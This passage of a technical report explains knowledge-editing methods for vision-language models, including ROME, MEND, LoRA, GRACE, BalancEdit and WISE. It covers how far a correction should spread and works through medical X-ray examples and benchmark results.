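| The same X-ray, which also shows an enlarged heart | Is the heart enlarged? | Yes | No |
| The same patient three months later, with the fluid gone | Is there fluid around the left lung? | No | No |

Four of the five questions are identical, yet the edit should affect only some of the answers. Similarity in wording also does not reliably show which other questions the edit should reach. "Is a left pleural effusion present?" should get the new answer even though it shares few words with the edited question. "Is there fluid around the right lung?" differs from the edited question by one word but asks about the other lung.

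**Another patient with the same finding** is the clearest case for applying the correction. How far the correction should reach depends on why the model failed. If the model misses only small amounts of fluid, the correction should apply to X-rays with small amounts of fluid. Zhu and colleagues choose their matching images using labels that a language model extracted from the original questions and answers.

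**The same disease on MRI** is harder to decide. Fluid looks different on an MRI scan, and a corrected X-ray doesn't show how. If the model already recognises fluid on MRI, its answer shouldn't change. If it doesn't, "Yes" is still the right answer, but the failure may be a separate mistake that needs its own edit. M3Bench counts fixes on the other type of scan towards generality and new errors there against locality. A low fix rate on this test is therefore weaker evidence against an editing method than a low fix rate on other patients' X-rays. An edit to a relational fact, such as a disease's treatment, doesn't raise this difficulty.

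An edit that corrects a model's answer about fluid on an X-ray should not change its answer about whether the heart is enlarged, because one finding doesn't determine the other. But the edit does have to change the answer to "Is this X-ray normal?" *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar difficulty in text when it tested SERAC on two kinds of question that an edit should not affect. SERAC preserved the model's behaviour on 89.3% of questions about subjects similar to the edited one, but on only 33.1% of unrelated questions about the edited subject itself. Its classifier had probably learned to treat the subject's name as a sign of relevance. Training the classifier on unrelated questions of this kind raised the second figure to 63.4%. A medical system could make the same error if it treated "the same X-ray" as a sign of relevance.

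**The same patient three months later** is a case that no kind of similarity can settle. The question and the patient are the same, and the new X-ray may look more like the edited one than another patient's does. But the edit should reach the other patient and not the follow-up, because only the other patient has fluid. M3Bench's follow-up test has 324 edits, and the finding may have persisted, cleared or newly appeared by the later image. In one failure that Zhu and colleagues describe, an edit taught the 34-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT-Vision to recognise consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces. The edited model then reported consolidation on the same patient's healthy image from three months later, which it had judged correctly before the edit.

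However, the edit should change the answers to some questions about the follow-up X-ray. If someone shows the model both X-rays and asks whether the fluid has cleared, the correct answer is "Yes". A model that still classifies the earlier X-ray as free of fluid can't give that answer for the right reason.

### Counterfactual edits

The scope of an edit is even harder to define when the edit is false. VLKEB and MedMKEB both use counterfactual edits, which replace a right answer with a wrong one to simulate a change of fact.

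Nikandrou and colleagues' objection about the relabelled nadaswaram also applies to medical images. Suppose an edit makes a model label a collapsed lung "fluid". Given an X-ray that really shows fluid, the model could still answer "fluid", so that two conditions share a name, or it could use another name, which the edit doesn't supply. The edit request doesn't specify which answer is correct. MedMKEB is particularly prone to this problem because it uses the most similar wrong option as the new answer. Real images of the condition that option names are likely to be among the hardest out-of-scope tests, but they have no defined correct answer.

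A locality score based on old answers hides the difficulty because it only checks whether the model's answers stay the same. A model that called real fluid "fluid" before the edit passes if it still does. Flip and fix rates require a right answer for every image, so the model's old answers can't serve as the reference. M3Bench's edits accordingly start from questions the model got wrong and install the true answer.

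There are good reasons for using counterfactual edits anyway. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced the ROME method and a collection of about 21,900 counterfactual edits, argues that they make a stricter test. Earlier benchmarks often asked for answers that the model already considered likely, so a small push could look like a successful edit. A false fact starts with a low probability, and making the model state it requires a substantial change. (The research that Hase and colleagues cite, which found false edits easier than real corrections, made a different comparison, so the two claims can both hold.)

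Nikandrou and colleagues also acknowledge that counterfactual edits work well for simulating changes in knowledge and don't depend on a particular model. Different models get different questions wrong, so a collection of real mistakes is specific to the model that made them. Wen and colleagues kept the questions that one medical model, Radiology-Infer-Mini, had answered incorrectly, and then used them to edit other models. Some of those models may already have been able to answer the questions correctly, leaving no mistake to correct.

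In medicine, counterfactual edits can reasonably test whether a method installs an answer without changing answers to questions far from the edit. They are poorly suited to testing whether the method keeps two similar diseases distinct, because the edit is designed to confuse them.

### How often a successful edit has the right scope

Separate averages for generality and locality don't show how many individual edits succeed on both. Li, Zhang and colleagues checked this in July 2026 for edits to LLaVA-v1.5, a general-purpose model. They used M-ORE, a method that writes a stream of corrections into a model's weights, and kept only the edits that had fully succeeded on the original question and image. They counted an edit as having the right scope if it scored at least 0.8 on both text and image generality and at least 0.95 on both kinds of locality.

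| Result among edits that succeeded on the original case | Share |
|---|---|
| Right scope | 62.2% |
| Failed to carry over to in-scope cases | 28.6% |
| Affected out-of-scope cases | 7.2% |
| Both failures | 2.0% |

More than a third of the apparently successful edits therefore had the wrong scope, and most of those reached too few cases. The exact shares depend on the thresholds and come from one method applied to one non-medical model. The share of edits that reached too far may be an underestimate for medicine, because the paper's main benchmarks come from MMEdit, whose out-of-scope images are a random sample, not lookalikes of the edited ones.

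Li and colleagues then built an editing method, ScopeEdit, to control how far each correction spreads. It splits the change to the weights into two parts. One part always applies and installs the correction. The other helps the correction carry over between text and images, and a number between 0 and 1, called a gate, determines its strength:

gate = σ(β(cos − τ)) × (shorter length / longer length)

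Here cos is the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of the edited image and the edited question, and the fraction compares the lengths of those representations. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, τ sets the similarity threshold, and β sets how sharply the gate opens. The correction spreads widely only if the two representations have similar directions and lengths.

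After 100 edits to LLaVA-v1.5 on an image-captioning test, ScopeEdit scored 86.4% on image generality and 92.3% on image locality, compared with 78.3% and 89.2% for M-ORE. The gains on a question-answering test were smaller. ScopeEdit computes the gate during the edit, using only the edited image and question. It has no corresponding check for new images, such as the same patient's X-ray three months later.

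## Changing the model's own weights

ScopeEdit and several older methods write each correction into the model's existing weights. The older methods were developed for text, and researchers now test them on medical images. The methods differ in which weights they change and how they calculate the change.

Most methods that change the model's weights target the feed-forward part of the language model's layers. In each layer, the attention part first moves information between tokens, which lets the end of a question draw on the visual words before it. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately with two grids of weights. The first converts the token's embedding into a longer list of numbers, and the second converts that list back to the original length.

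### Fine-tuning one part

Fine-tuning becomes an editing method when it trains on a single edit request and changes only one part of the model. It starts by running the X-ray and the question through the model and calculating the loss, which is high when the desired answer is unlikely:

L = −log p(y* | I, q)

It then computes the gradient ∇L for the chosen grid of weights W and takes a small step against it, with η setting the size of the step:

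W′ = W − η ∇L

A few repetitions are usually enough to turn "No" into "Yes". Xu and colleagues use two versions. One changes only the last layer of the language model, and the other changes only the projector or its equivalent. (LoRA, a common variant of fine-tuning, leaves the original grids alone and trains small additions to them.)

Neither version depends on a theory of where the model stores a fact. The last layer is a convenient target because it acts almost directly on the next word, so changing it can force nearly any answer. Changing the projector alters the visual words instead. Every image passes through the projector, so the change can affect answers about any image. Questions without an image bypass it, so their answers stay the same.

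*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of fine-tuning on three general-purpose models using FGVEdit, a benchmark that asks several questions about the same image. Some questions follow logically from the edit. Others concern something else in the picture, much like asking about an enlarged heart on the X-ray that shows fluid. After the language model was fine-tuned, all three models gave the desired answer every time. But they answered only 13% to 28% of the related questions correctly and kept only 18% to 36% of their old answers about the rest of the image. Fine-tuning the vision side preserved all the text-only answers but only 5% to 24% of the answers about the rest of the image.

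Results for fine-tuning also depend heavily on the set-up. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the same layer of BLIP-2 as Gu and colleagues, but on a different benchmark, and the model got only 58% of the words in the desired answers right.

As a safeguard, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) limit how much an edit may change the model's answers, rather than how far it may move the weights. They argue in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* that the relation between weights and answers is highly non-linear, so even a tiny change in the weights can alter the answers to many questions.

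### Training a second network to make the edit

In De Cao and colleagues' method, Knowledge Editor, the second network reads the question, the model's current answer and the desired answer. It also receives the ordinary fine-tuning gradient, which it adjusts to produce the change:

ΔW = g · (A ⊙ ∇L + B)

The grid A rescales each entry of the gradient (⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication), and the grid B adds another change. The number g, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the result to apply to this grid of weights. The second network produces new values of A, B and g for each edit.

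The network learns to do this from a large collection of practice edits. For each edit, it is trained to make the edited model give the new answer to the question and to rewordings of it, while keeping the KL divergence on other questions below a limit that tightens as training goes on. The network also learns where to make changes, so nobody has to choose the weights in advance. De Cao and colleagues found that it concentrated the changes in a small part of the model, which was not the part with the largest gradients.

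In its original form, the second network reads only text. In a medical vision-language model, the X-ray would therefore affect the edit only through the gradient.

Knowledge Editor also has trouble with large models. In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested it on four language models with 2.7 to 11 billion parameters, and its success rate never exceeded 4%. Xu and colleagues could not train it for HuatuoGPT-Vision because it needed more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on their processor.

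Mitchell and colleagues' own method, MEND, copes with larger models by taking advantage of the gradient's structure. For a grid W in the feed-forward part, the gradient is a sum with one term for each token i:

∇L = Σᵢ δᵢ uᵢᵀ

Here uᵢ is the list of numbers that enters the grid for that token, and δᵢ lists how the loss would change with each number that comes out. The raised T means uᵢ is written as a row. Multiplying the column δᵢ by the row uᵢᵀ gives what is called a rank-one grid, in which the entry in row a and column b is the a-th number in δᵢ times the b-th number in uᵢ.

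This saves an enormous amount of computation. A grid with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries, but two lists of 4,096 numbers describe each token's share of the gradient completely. MEND's network takes in these two lists and returns two new ones of the same lengths, δ̃ᵢ and ũᵢ. The edited weights are:

W′ = W − α Σᵢ δ̃ᵢ ũᵢᵀ

MEND learns a separate step size α for each layer. Before training, the network returns its inputs unchanged, so MEND begins as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning and learns to improve on it. When Mitchell and colleagues started from random weights instead, edit success fell from 86% to 27% in a test on a small text model.

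Each training step uses a practice edit, a reworded version of it (x′, with answer y′) and an unrelated input chosen at random (x₀). MEND makes the edit, and then measures:

training loss = 0.1 × (−log p after(y′ | x′)) + KL(p before(· | x₀) ‖ p after(· | x₀))

The first term is small if the correction carries over to the new wording, and the second is small if the unrelated answer keeps its old probabilities. Training adjusts only the second network, and the model itself doesn't change until someone requests a real edit.

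MEND's user must choose which layers to edit, and Mitchell and colleagues chose the last three for most of their models. Changing those layers can correct an answer even if the fact isn't stored there. MEND also makes a stronger assumption, that future edits will resemble the practice edits. Training on random unrelated inputs also gives the network little practice at protecting facts closely related to the edited one. In one of the paper's examples, MEND correctly updated a model's answer about the president of Mexico, but the model then gave the same man's name when asked for the vice-president.

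Both methods work on images without any change of principle, since the gradient comes from the whole input. Cheng and colleagues compared them with fine-tuning on BLIP-2:

| Method | Words correct in the edited answer | Text locality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, last language layer | 58.0% | 21.7% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning, connecting module | 61.0% | 100% | 8.5% |
| Knowledge Editor | 92.6% | 90.3% | 52.5% |
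| MEND | 99.4% | 99.9% | 96.7% |

MEND's high image-locality scores were measured on random out-of-scope images. FGVEdit instead asks other questions about the edited image itself. On this benchmark, Gu and colleagues found that MEND preserved 71.6% of BLIP-2's answers but only 19.8% of those from InternVL3.5, a newer model.

### ROME and the idea of a stored fact

Unlike fine-tuning and MEND, ROME depends on a theory of where a language model stores facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* bases this theory on an experiment called causal tracing. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They then added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle", so that the model could no longer identify it. Finally, they restored the original values at one place in the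 network at a time to see where this would bring back "Seattle".

Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the feed-forward outputs of ten neighbouring middle layers at the last token of the subject's name raised it to 15.0%. Restoring the attention outputs there raised it much less. The researchers concluded that the feed-forward parts of the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the sentence.

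ROME therefore treats the second grid in one of these feed-forward parts, W, as a store of keys and values. The list of numbers that enters the grid is the key, k, and represents the subject. The list that comes out, v = Wk, is the value and represents what the model recalls about it. An edit has three steps:

1. **Find the key.** ROME runs the subject's name through the model after various short, random pieces of text. It records the list entering W at the name's last token each time and averages the results to get k*.
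2. **Find the value.** ROME searches for a list v* that makes the new answer likely when it replaces the grid's output at that token. A penalty discourages values that would change what kind of thing the model takes the subject to be.
3. **Change the grid.** ROME changes W so that k* now produces v*, while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

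W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The list v* − Wk* is the gap between the new value and the old one. The grid C summarises the keys the model normally uses, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. To calculate C, ROME collects keys from a large sample of Wikipedia text, makes them the columns of a grid K, and computes C = KKᵀ. The added term is a column times a row, so it is a rank-one change. The edit works because, when W′ is multiplied by k*, the denominator cancels and leaves Wk* + (v* − Wk*) = v*.

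### A worked example

Real keys have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show what the formula does. Let W = [1 0; 0 1], where the semicolon separates the rows, so that W returns every key unchanged. Suppose the key to edit is k* = (1, 0) and its new value should be v* = (0, 2). Setting C to [1 0; 0 1] as well ignores the other keys for now.

The gap is (0, 2) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2), and the denominator is 1, so Λ = (−1, 2). The rank-one change is [−1 0; 2 0], which gives:

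W′ = [0 0; 2 1]

The target key now produces (0, 2), as intended. A key at right angles to it, (0, 1), still produces (0, 1). But the key (0.8, 0.6), whose cosine similarity to k* is 0.8, used to produce (0.8, 0.6) and now produces (0, 2.2), because its output shifts by 80% of the change intended for k*.

The matrix C is meant to prevent this. If C is computed from two keys the model often uses, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), then C = [1.64 0.48; 0.48 0.36], and the same formula gives W′ = [0 1.33; 2 −1.67] after rounding.

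| Key | Value before | Value after, ignoring other keys | Value after, with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the target | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 2.2) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.33, −1.67) |

The overlapping key is now safe, but the third key, which wasn't in the sample, has changed a lot. A real layer has far more keys than it can protect, so C gives more protection to those that are common in the sample. This is worrying for medical images because their embeddings tend to be so similar. Zhu and colleagues didn't compare ROME's keys, but if those keys overlap as much as the embeddings they did compare, a sample of Wikipedia text may offer them little protection.

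### How well ROME works on text

The ROME paper compared ROME with the other methods on 7,500 of its false facts. An edit should not change the answers for neighbouring subjects. If it moves the Eiffel Tower to another city, for example, the Louvre should still be in Paris. The last column shows how often the model still gave a neighbouring subject's true answer a higher probability than the new one.

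| Method, on GPT-2 XL | New answer preferred | Preferred with other wordings | Neighbours keep the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Knowledge Editor | 84.3% | 75.4% | 30.9% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Only ROME did well in all three columns. Training MEND on this kind of fact beforehand raised its score for other wordings to 97.0%, but its score for neighbours fell to 5.5%. ROME is slower than MEND, however. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, reports that making 10,000 edits to a 6-billion-parameter model took about 12.3 hours with ROME and 98 seconds with MEND, once trained.

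Even a successful ROME edit works in only one direction, so changing the model's output about the Space Needle doesn't change its output about Seattle's landmark. The edited model may also generate false details that fit the new fact. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text saying he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

It is also unclear how far ROME's success supports the theory behind it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports "surprising differences" between where causal tracing locates facts and where editing works. Editing a layer can change the model's answer even if that layer did not store the original one.

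### When the image supplies the subject

ROME's first step requires the last token of the subject's name. When a model is asked "Is there fluid around the left lung?" about an X-ray, the subject is whatever the image shows at the base of the lung, and no word in the question names it. The evidence is somewhere among the image tokens, which are arranged by position in the image, and none of them corresponds to the last token of a name.

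An editor could take the key from another token, but each choice has a drawback. The word "lung" appears in the same question about every patient, including those without fluid. A single visual word covers one small patch, and the fluid may be in a different patch on the next X-ray. The last token of the question can draw on both the image and the words, but it mixes the finding with everything else the model has taken from them. ROME also averages its key over different surrounding texts to make it stable. Doing the same for a finding would mean averaging over many patients' X-rays, but an edit request contains only one.

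The problem is smaller for relational facts. An editor can state a new treatment for lung cancer in words, and "lung cancer" provides the key. For the edit to also work when the model recognises the cancer on a scan, the scan must produce a similar key inside the model, which ROME does not ensure.

Causal tracing also takes a lot of computation with images, because it requires running the model many times and each image adds many tokens. Gu and colleagues measured about six and a half minutes per example on BLIP-2. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested ROME.

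Fine-tuning and MEND don't require a subject, so the missing name isn't a problem for them. But their gradient is computed from the question, the finding and the rest of the X-ray together, so it doesn't single out the fluid as the part that matters.

### Two recent attempts to limit side effects

Two methods from May 2026 address this problem from opposite sides. Gu and colleagues try to keep unrelated questions away from the edit. Their method, LDKE, first chooses layers separately for each edit request. It takes the model's internal state at the last token of the question, converts it into word probabilities before and after each feed-forward part, and compares the probability of the desired answer:

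contribution of a layer = log p after(y*) − log p before(y*)

The method edits the layers in the second half of the network that have the highest contributions. The calculation takes about 5 milliseconds, far faster than causal tracing. But it identifies layers that already push the model towards the desired answer, which may not be the layers that caused the mistake.

A network modelled on MEND then computes the weight changes. LDKE also keeps the original weights, and a small classifier chooses between the two sets for each new question. It compares the new question and image with the edited ones, and uses the edited weights only if the similarity is at least 0.5. Without special training, this comparison would barely distinguish related questions from unrelated ones. In BLIP-2, the average similarity to the edited case was 0.75 for related questions and 0.68 for unrelated questions about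 the same image. Training the classifier on examples of both kinds changed these figures to 0.70 and 0.30.

| Model | Related questions correct, MEND | Related questions correct, LDKE | Other answers about the image kept, MEND | Other answers about the image kept, LDKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 59.0% | 61.1% | 71.6% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 47.0% | 53.2% | 62.8% | 65.2% |
| InternVL3.5 | 70.9% | 73.3% | 19.8% | 23.5% |

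The improvement is substantial only for BLIP-2, the oldest of the three models. When the classifier selects the original weights, the answer can't change, so on InternVL3.5 it must have wrongly selected the edited weights for most of the unrelated questions. LDKE also fails when edits accumulate, with reliability close to zero after ten edits in a row. Gu and colleagues explain that the network that computes the changes was trained using the original model, and each edit moves the weights further from the original ones.

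*Beyond Binary Edits* (2026) introduces ASAM, an addition to other editors that is meant to make a correction carry over to more inputs. Before changing any weights, ASAM computes a gradient for the embeddings of the image and the question, then shifts the embeddings slightly in the direction that makes the desired answer less likely. Four such shifts produce four difficult variants of the edit request.

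ASAM next trains the edited layer to represent the variants and the original in the same way. It scales each internal representation to length 1, stacks them as the rows of a grid, and computes the grid's singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how much the rows spread along different directions. If all the rows are identical, only σ₁ is above zero. The method adds a penalty that shrinks as σ₁ comes to dominate:

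penalty = −log( exp(σ₁/τ) / Σⱼ exp(σⱼ/τ) )

The constant τ controls how sharply the penalty responds. On BLIP-2, ASAM raised the generality of WISE, an editor that keeps its changes in a separate memory, from 84.8% to 94.0%. It raised MEND's generality only from 94.2% to 94.7%. ASAM barely changed WISE's very poor image locality, which went from 9.0% to 9.7%. After 100 edits in a row, generality was 50.9% with ASAM and 34.9% without it, but image locality was lower with ASAM (3.4% compared with 7.3%).

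Neither team tested medical images. ASAM's central assumption, that inputs very close to the edited one have the same meaning, would be harder to defend for such images. For instance, a model that learned to represent a skin fold and the edge of a collapsed lung identically could no longer tell them apart.

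## Adding adapters and gated edits

When an editor changes a model's weights directly, every X-ray passes through the changed weights, whether or not the correction concerns it. An editor can instead leave the original weights fixed and add an adapter or a gated edit. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that alters the model. A gated edit is a correction stored beside the model and applied only when an input resembles the stored case closely enough. SERAC and LDKE use classifiers to gate their edits in this way.

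### LoRA, an adapter without a gate

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, wanted to adapt one large language model to many tasks without storing a full copy of it for each. Their method freezes a grid of weights W₀ and trains two thin grids, A and B, beside it. For an input x, the output becomes:

h = W₀x + s · BAx

A reduces the input to a short list of r numbers, B expands that list to the length of the output, and s is a fixed scaling factor. B starts as all zeros, so the adapter changes nothing until training begins.

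The number of added weights is r × (input length + output length), as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains. In the text model Llama-2-7B, the second feed-forward grid in each layer takes in 11,008 numbers and returns 4,096, so it has about 45.1 million weights. With r = 16, the value Zhu and colleagues used for their medical edits, an adapter for that grid needs far fewer:

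16 × (11,008 + 4,096) = 241,664

That is about 0.5% of the grid. Zhu and colleagues attached adapters to the feed-forward part of every language layer, which added about 18 million weights to BioMed-Qwen2-VL.

Detaching the adapter restores the original model exactly. Adapters also take little storage space. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues reduced the file for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

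The developer can also merge a LoRA adapter into the model by computing W = W₀ + s · BA and saving the result. The merged model runs as fast as the original, but nobody can separate the adapter from the original weights by inspecting W alone. Subtracting s · BA recovers W₀ if someone kept A and B. A ROME edit can be undone in the same way, because its rank-one change has the form BA with r = 1.

An adapter kept separate from the model's weights still applies to every input, because the formula adds BAx for every x. An adapter trained to answer "Yes" about one patient's fluid is also used when the model processes a healthy lung or a brain scan. When Zhu and colleagues trained LoRA on brain and lung corrections only, the model's average representations of abdomen and heart images changed too. Hu and colleagues mention that a developer who leaves adapters unmerged could choose among them for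 each input, but LoRA has no rule for choosing.

### GRACE and the radius

Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, wanted to correct text models repeatedly while people were using them. GRACE attaches a list of entries, called a codebook, to one layer of the model. Each entry has three parts:

- **A key, k**, which is the list of numbers that reached the layer at the last token of the edited prompt.
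- **A value, v**, which is a list that can replace the layer's output at that token.
- **A radius, ε**, which sets how close a new input must come to the key.

GRACE starts v at random and adjusts it by gradient descent, in 100 steps, to make the desired answer likely. For a new input, let h be the list that reaches the layer at the last token. GRACE finds the nearest key and applies this rule:

output = v if distance(h, k) < ε

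output = the layer's ordinary output otherwise

The distance is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the two lists, treated as points in space. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2025) adapted GRACE to images in *BalancEdit* by placing the image embeddings before the question, so that the last token can use information from both.

New entries all start with the same radius, but later edits can change it. If a new edit falls close to an existing key and has the same desired answer, GRACE enlarges the existing radius to cover it. If the desired answers differ, GRACE adds a second entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the keys. Because edits can share entries, Hartvigsen and colleagues needed only 137 keys for 1,000 question-answering edits to T5, a small text model.

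This rule would have difficulty with medical questions, because two patients' X-rays can look much alike and come with the same question but have opposite right answers. Each such pair of corrections shrinks both radii. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, observed this kind of shrinkage when they edited Llama-2-7B with text questions. The radii soon became so small that new wordings of an edited question fell outside them. This happened with starting radii anywhere from 1 to 500.

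After a single edit, GRACE scored 36% on new wordings, the same as the unedited model on that dataset, but after 1,000 edits it scored 8%. Some new wordings had presumably triggered the value stored for another question, because a closed gate leaves the old answer in place and so can't explain the drop alone. Wang and colleagues suspect that the last token poorly summarizes a question's meaning in this type of model.

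A radius can also be too large. Zhu and colleagues ran GRACE with a distance based on cosine similarity and a starting radius of 1.0. If that distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, as is usual, the radius covers every input whose similarity to the key is above zero. Since no medical pair they compared had a similarity below zero, a new entry would apply to nearly any medical input until a conflicting edit shrank its radius.

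### BalancEdit and a radius for each edit

In BalancEdit, Guo and colleagues calculate a radius for each edit instead of giving every edit the same starting radius, because corrections differ in how far they should reach. For example, a new name for one cat should affect only that cat, but a new name for a breed should affect every cat of that breed.

BalancEdit also differs from GRACE in what it stores. Its key is an average of the embeddings that the edited image and question produce just before the chosen layer. In a LLaVA-type model, where 576 image tokens accompany a question of perhaps ten tokens, this average would reflect the image much more than the wording. BalancEdit stores a fine-tuned copy of the layer's weights instead of a fixed value, so the output still depends on the new input when the gate opens.

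To set the radius, BalancEdit measures two distances from the key. One is to the same image with a reworded question, which should count as the same case. The other is to a completely black image with the original question, which should not. The radius lies between them:

ε = (1 − w) × distance to reworded question + w × distance to black image

The gate opens if a new input's distance to the nearest key is at most that key's ε. A larger w usually widens the gate, because the black image is normally further away than the reworded question.

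*BalancEdit* defines this weight, α, inconsistently. The formula in its main text applies α to the black image, but its appendix and experiments apply it to the reworded question. In the experiments, α = 0 gave the widest gate. With that setting, the general-purpose model MiniGPT-4 gave the new answer on 95.2% of related images but kept only 16.3% of its answers on unrelated ones. With α = 1, the figures were 24.2% and 100%.

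Zhu and colleagues followed the main-text formula. Both teams used α = 0.2 for some models, but this gives the black image 80% of the weight in Guo and colleagues' experiments and only 20% in Zhu and colleagues' medical tests. Copying the setting from one paper to the other therefore produces a very different gate, and Zhu and colleagues found that medical results were highly sensitive to it.

Guo and colleagues tested the method with false facts, such as "Lenovo" for the brand of an HP computer. The edit should carry over to other pictures of HP computers and leave the answer for a Dell alone. These are their results on BLIP-2:

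| Method | New answer on other wordings | New answer on other images | Answers on lookalikes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 14.0% | 15.2% | Not applicable |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 99.5% | 96.8% | 0.4% |
| MEND | 82.8% | 88.3% | 28.9% |
| GRACE | 50.7% | 28.3% | 94.5% |
| BalancEdit | 98.9% | 65.4% | 61.2% |

BalancEdit avoids the worst failures of the other methods, but it still changed almost four in ten answers about lookalikes.

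The black image is a weak guide to where a medical correction should stop applying. It contains no anatomy, so the distance to it mostly reflects how an X-ray differs from a blank image. The correction has to distinguish lungs with fluid from lungs without it, and two chest X-rays are probably much closer to each other than either is to a black image. A healthy patient's X-ray would be a more informative counterexample, but an edit request doesn't include one. Guo and colleagues found that white images worked about as well as black ones, while randomly chosen unrelated examples worked less well.

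### WISE and the side copy

WISE does not store a key for each correction. It copies the second feed-forward grid of one layer, W, and trains only the copy, W′. To choose between them for a new input, it calculates how much difference the copy would make:

score = ‖a · (W′ − W)‖

Here a is the vector that enters the matrix, and the bars mean the length of the resulting vector. WISE uses the copy if the score is above the lowest score of any edit made so far.

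This works only if the copy barely changes the output for unrelated inputs, so WISE also trains for that. Its loss penalises scores above 5 on unrelated examples, scores below 20 on edited ones, and gaps of less than 10 between the two. The editor must therefore supply unrelated examples, which GRACE and BalancEdit don't need. X-rays of healthy lungs would be the obvious choice for the fluid correction, but Wang and colleagues worked only with text.

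As edits accumulate, the threshold can fall but never rise. If the copy learns one correction weakly, the gate opens more easily for every later input.

To limit interference, WISE divides the edits into groups and trains each group on a random 20% of the weights in its own version of the copy. It then merges the versions into one. After 1,000 edits to Llama-2-7B, the results were:

| Method | Edited questions | New wordings | Unrelated answers kept |
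|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 93% | 8% | 100% |
| WISE | 77% | 72% | 100% |

The last column is an easy test because its questions were unrelated to the edits. In the BLIP-2 experiments with ASAM, WISE changed most answers about images.

A variant of WISE keeps several copies and uses the one with the highest score. After 3,000 edits, it chose the right copy only about 60% of the time, apparently because many of the edited questions were similar. Reusing earlier edits during training raised the rate to nearly 88%.

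### One X-ray correction and the patients who follow

Suppose a clinician corrects the model after it misses the fluid around the left lung, and the hospital stores the correction with BalancEdit. The system runs the X-ray and the question through the model and saves the average embedding as the key. It then fine-tunes a copy of the layer until the model answers "Yes".

Next it sets the radius. The distances here are invented for illustration. Say the same X-ray with "Is a left pleural effusion present?" is 2 units from the key, and the black image is 10 units away. With w = 0.3, the radius is:

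ε = 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4

Four more X-rays then arrive with the original question. Without the edit, the model would answer "No" to all of them.

| New X-ray | Distance from key | Gate | Model's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another patient with fluid in the same place | 3.5 | Opens | Yes | Yes |
| A patient without fluid | 6 | Stays closed | No | No |
| A patient with fluid and an enlarged heart | 5 | Stays closed | No | Yes |
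| The first patient three months later, with the fluid gone | 1.5 | Opens | Yes | No |

The gate works as intended in the first two rows. In the third row it stays closed on a case that needs the correction, and in the fourth it opens on one that doesn't. Adjusting the radius can't fix both errors, because it would have to be at least 5 to include the patient with the enlarged heart and less than 1.5 to exclude the follow-up.

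Zhu and colleagues found both kinds of error with BalancEdit on the larger HuatuoGPT-Vision. One edit taught the model to identify a single brain lesion, but the correction failed on an image of the same patient with one more lesion. The other error was the false report of consolidation described earlier. In the table, the edited layer answers "Yes" whenever the gate opens. A real edited layer might still answer "No" for a clear lung, although its training included only the case where the answer was "Yes".

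With GRACE, the same correction would take much less space, but the gate would depend on the last token and a preset radius. When open, the gate would insert the same list of numbers for every patient. With WISE, the fluid correction would be stored in the same copy as all the other corrections, and a new X-ray would use that copy if its score passed the common threshold.

### Compared with changing the weights

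Researchers group these methods in different ways. Zhu and colleagues call LoRA and MEND "gradient-based" and GRACE and BalancEdit "memory-based". Wen and colleagues class LoRA as fine-tuning, WISE as memory-enhanced editing and GRACE as parameter injection, but later call all three "internal parametric methods". This report classifies methods by whether a correction acts on every input. LoRA is therefore an ungated adapter, which becomes a weight edit once merged. GRACE, BalancEdit and WISE are gated edits.

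The storage figures below assume embeddings of 4,096 numbers and a feed-forward grid the size of the one in Llama-2-7B.

| Method | Extra numbers stored | How to remove one correction |
|---|---|---|
| ROME or merged LoRA | None in the running model | Subtract the change, if someone kept it |
| Separate LoRA, r = 16 | 241,664 per adapter | Detach its adapter |
| GRACE | 8,193 per key | Delete its entry |
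| BalancEdit | About 45.1 million per copied grid | Delete its entry |
| WISE | About 45.1 million in total | Retrain the shared copy |

BalancEdit can require a lot of storage. Two hundred corrections with a separate copy each would take about 9 billion parameters, more than the 7 billion in the model itself. The total may be lower, because an edit that falls within an existing entry's radius continues training that entry's copy. Checking the gates also slows the model. GRACE made a small T5 model 1.32 times slower, although the delay did not grow with the codebook, and WISE added about 3% to Llama-2-7B's response time.

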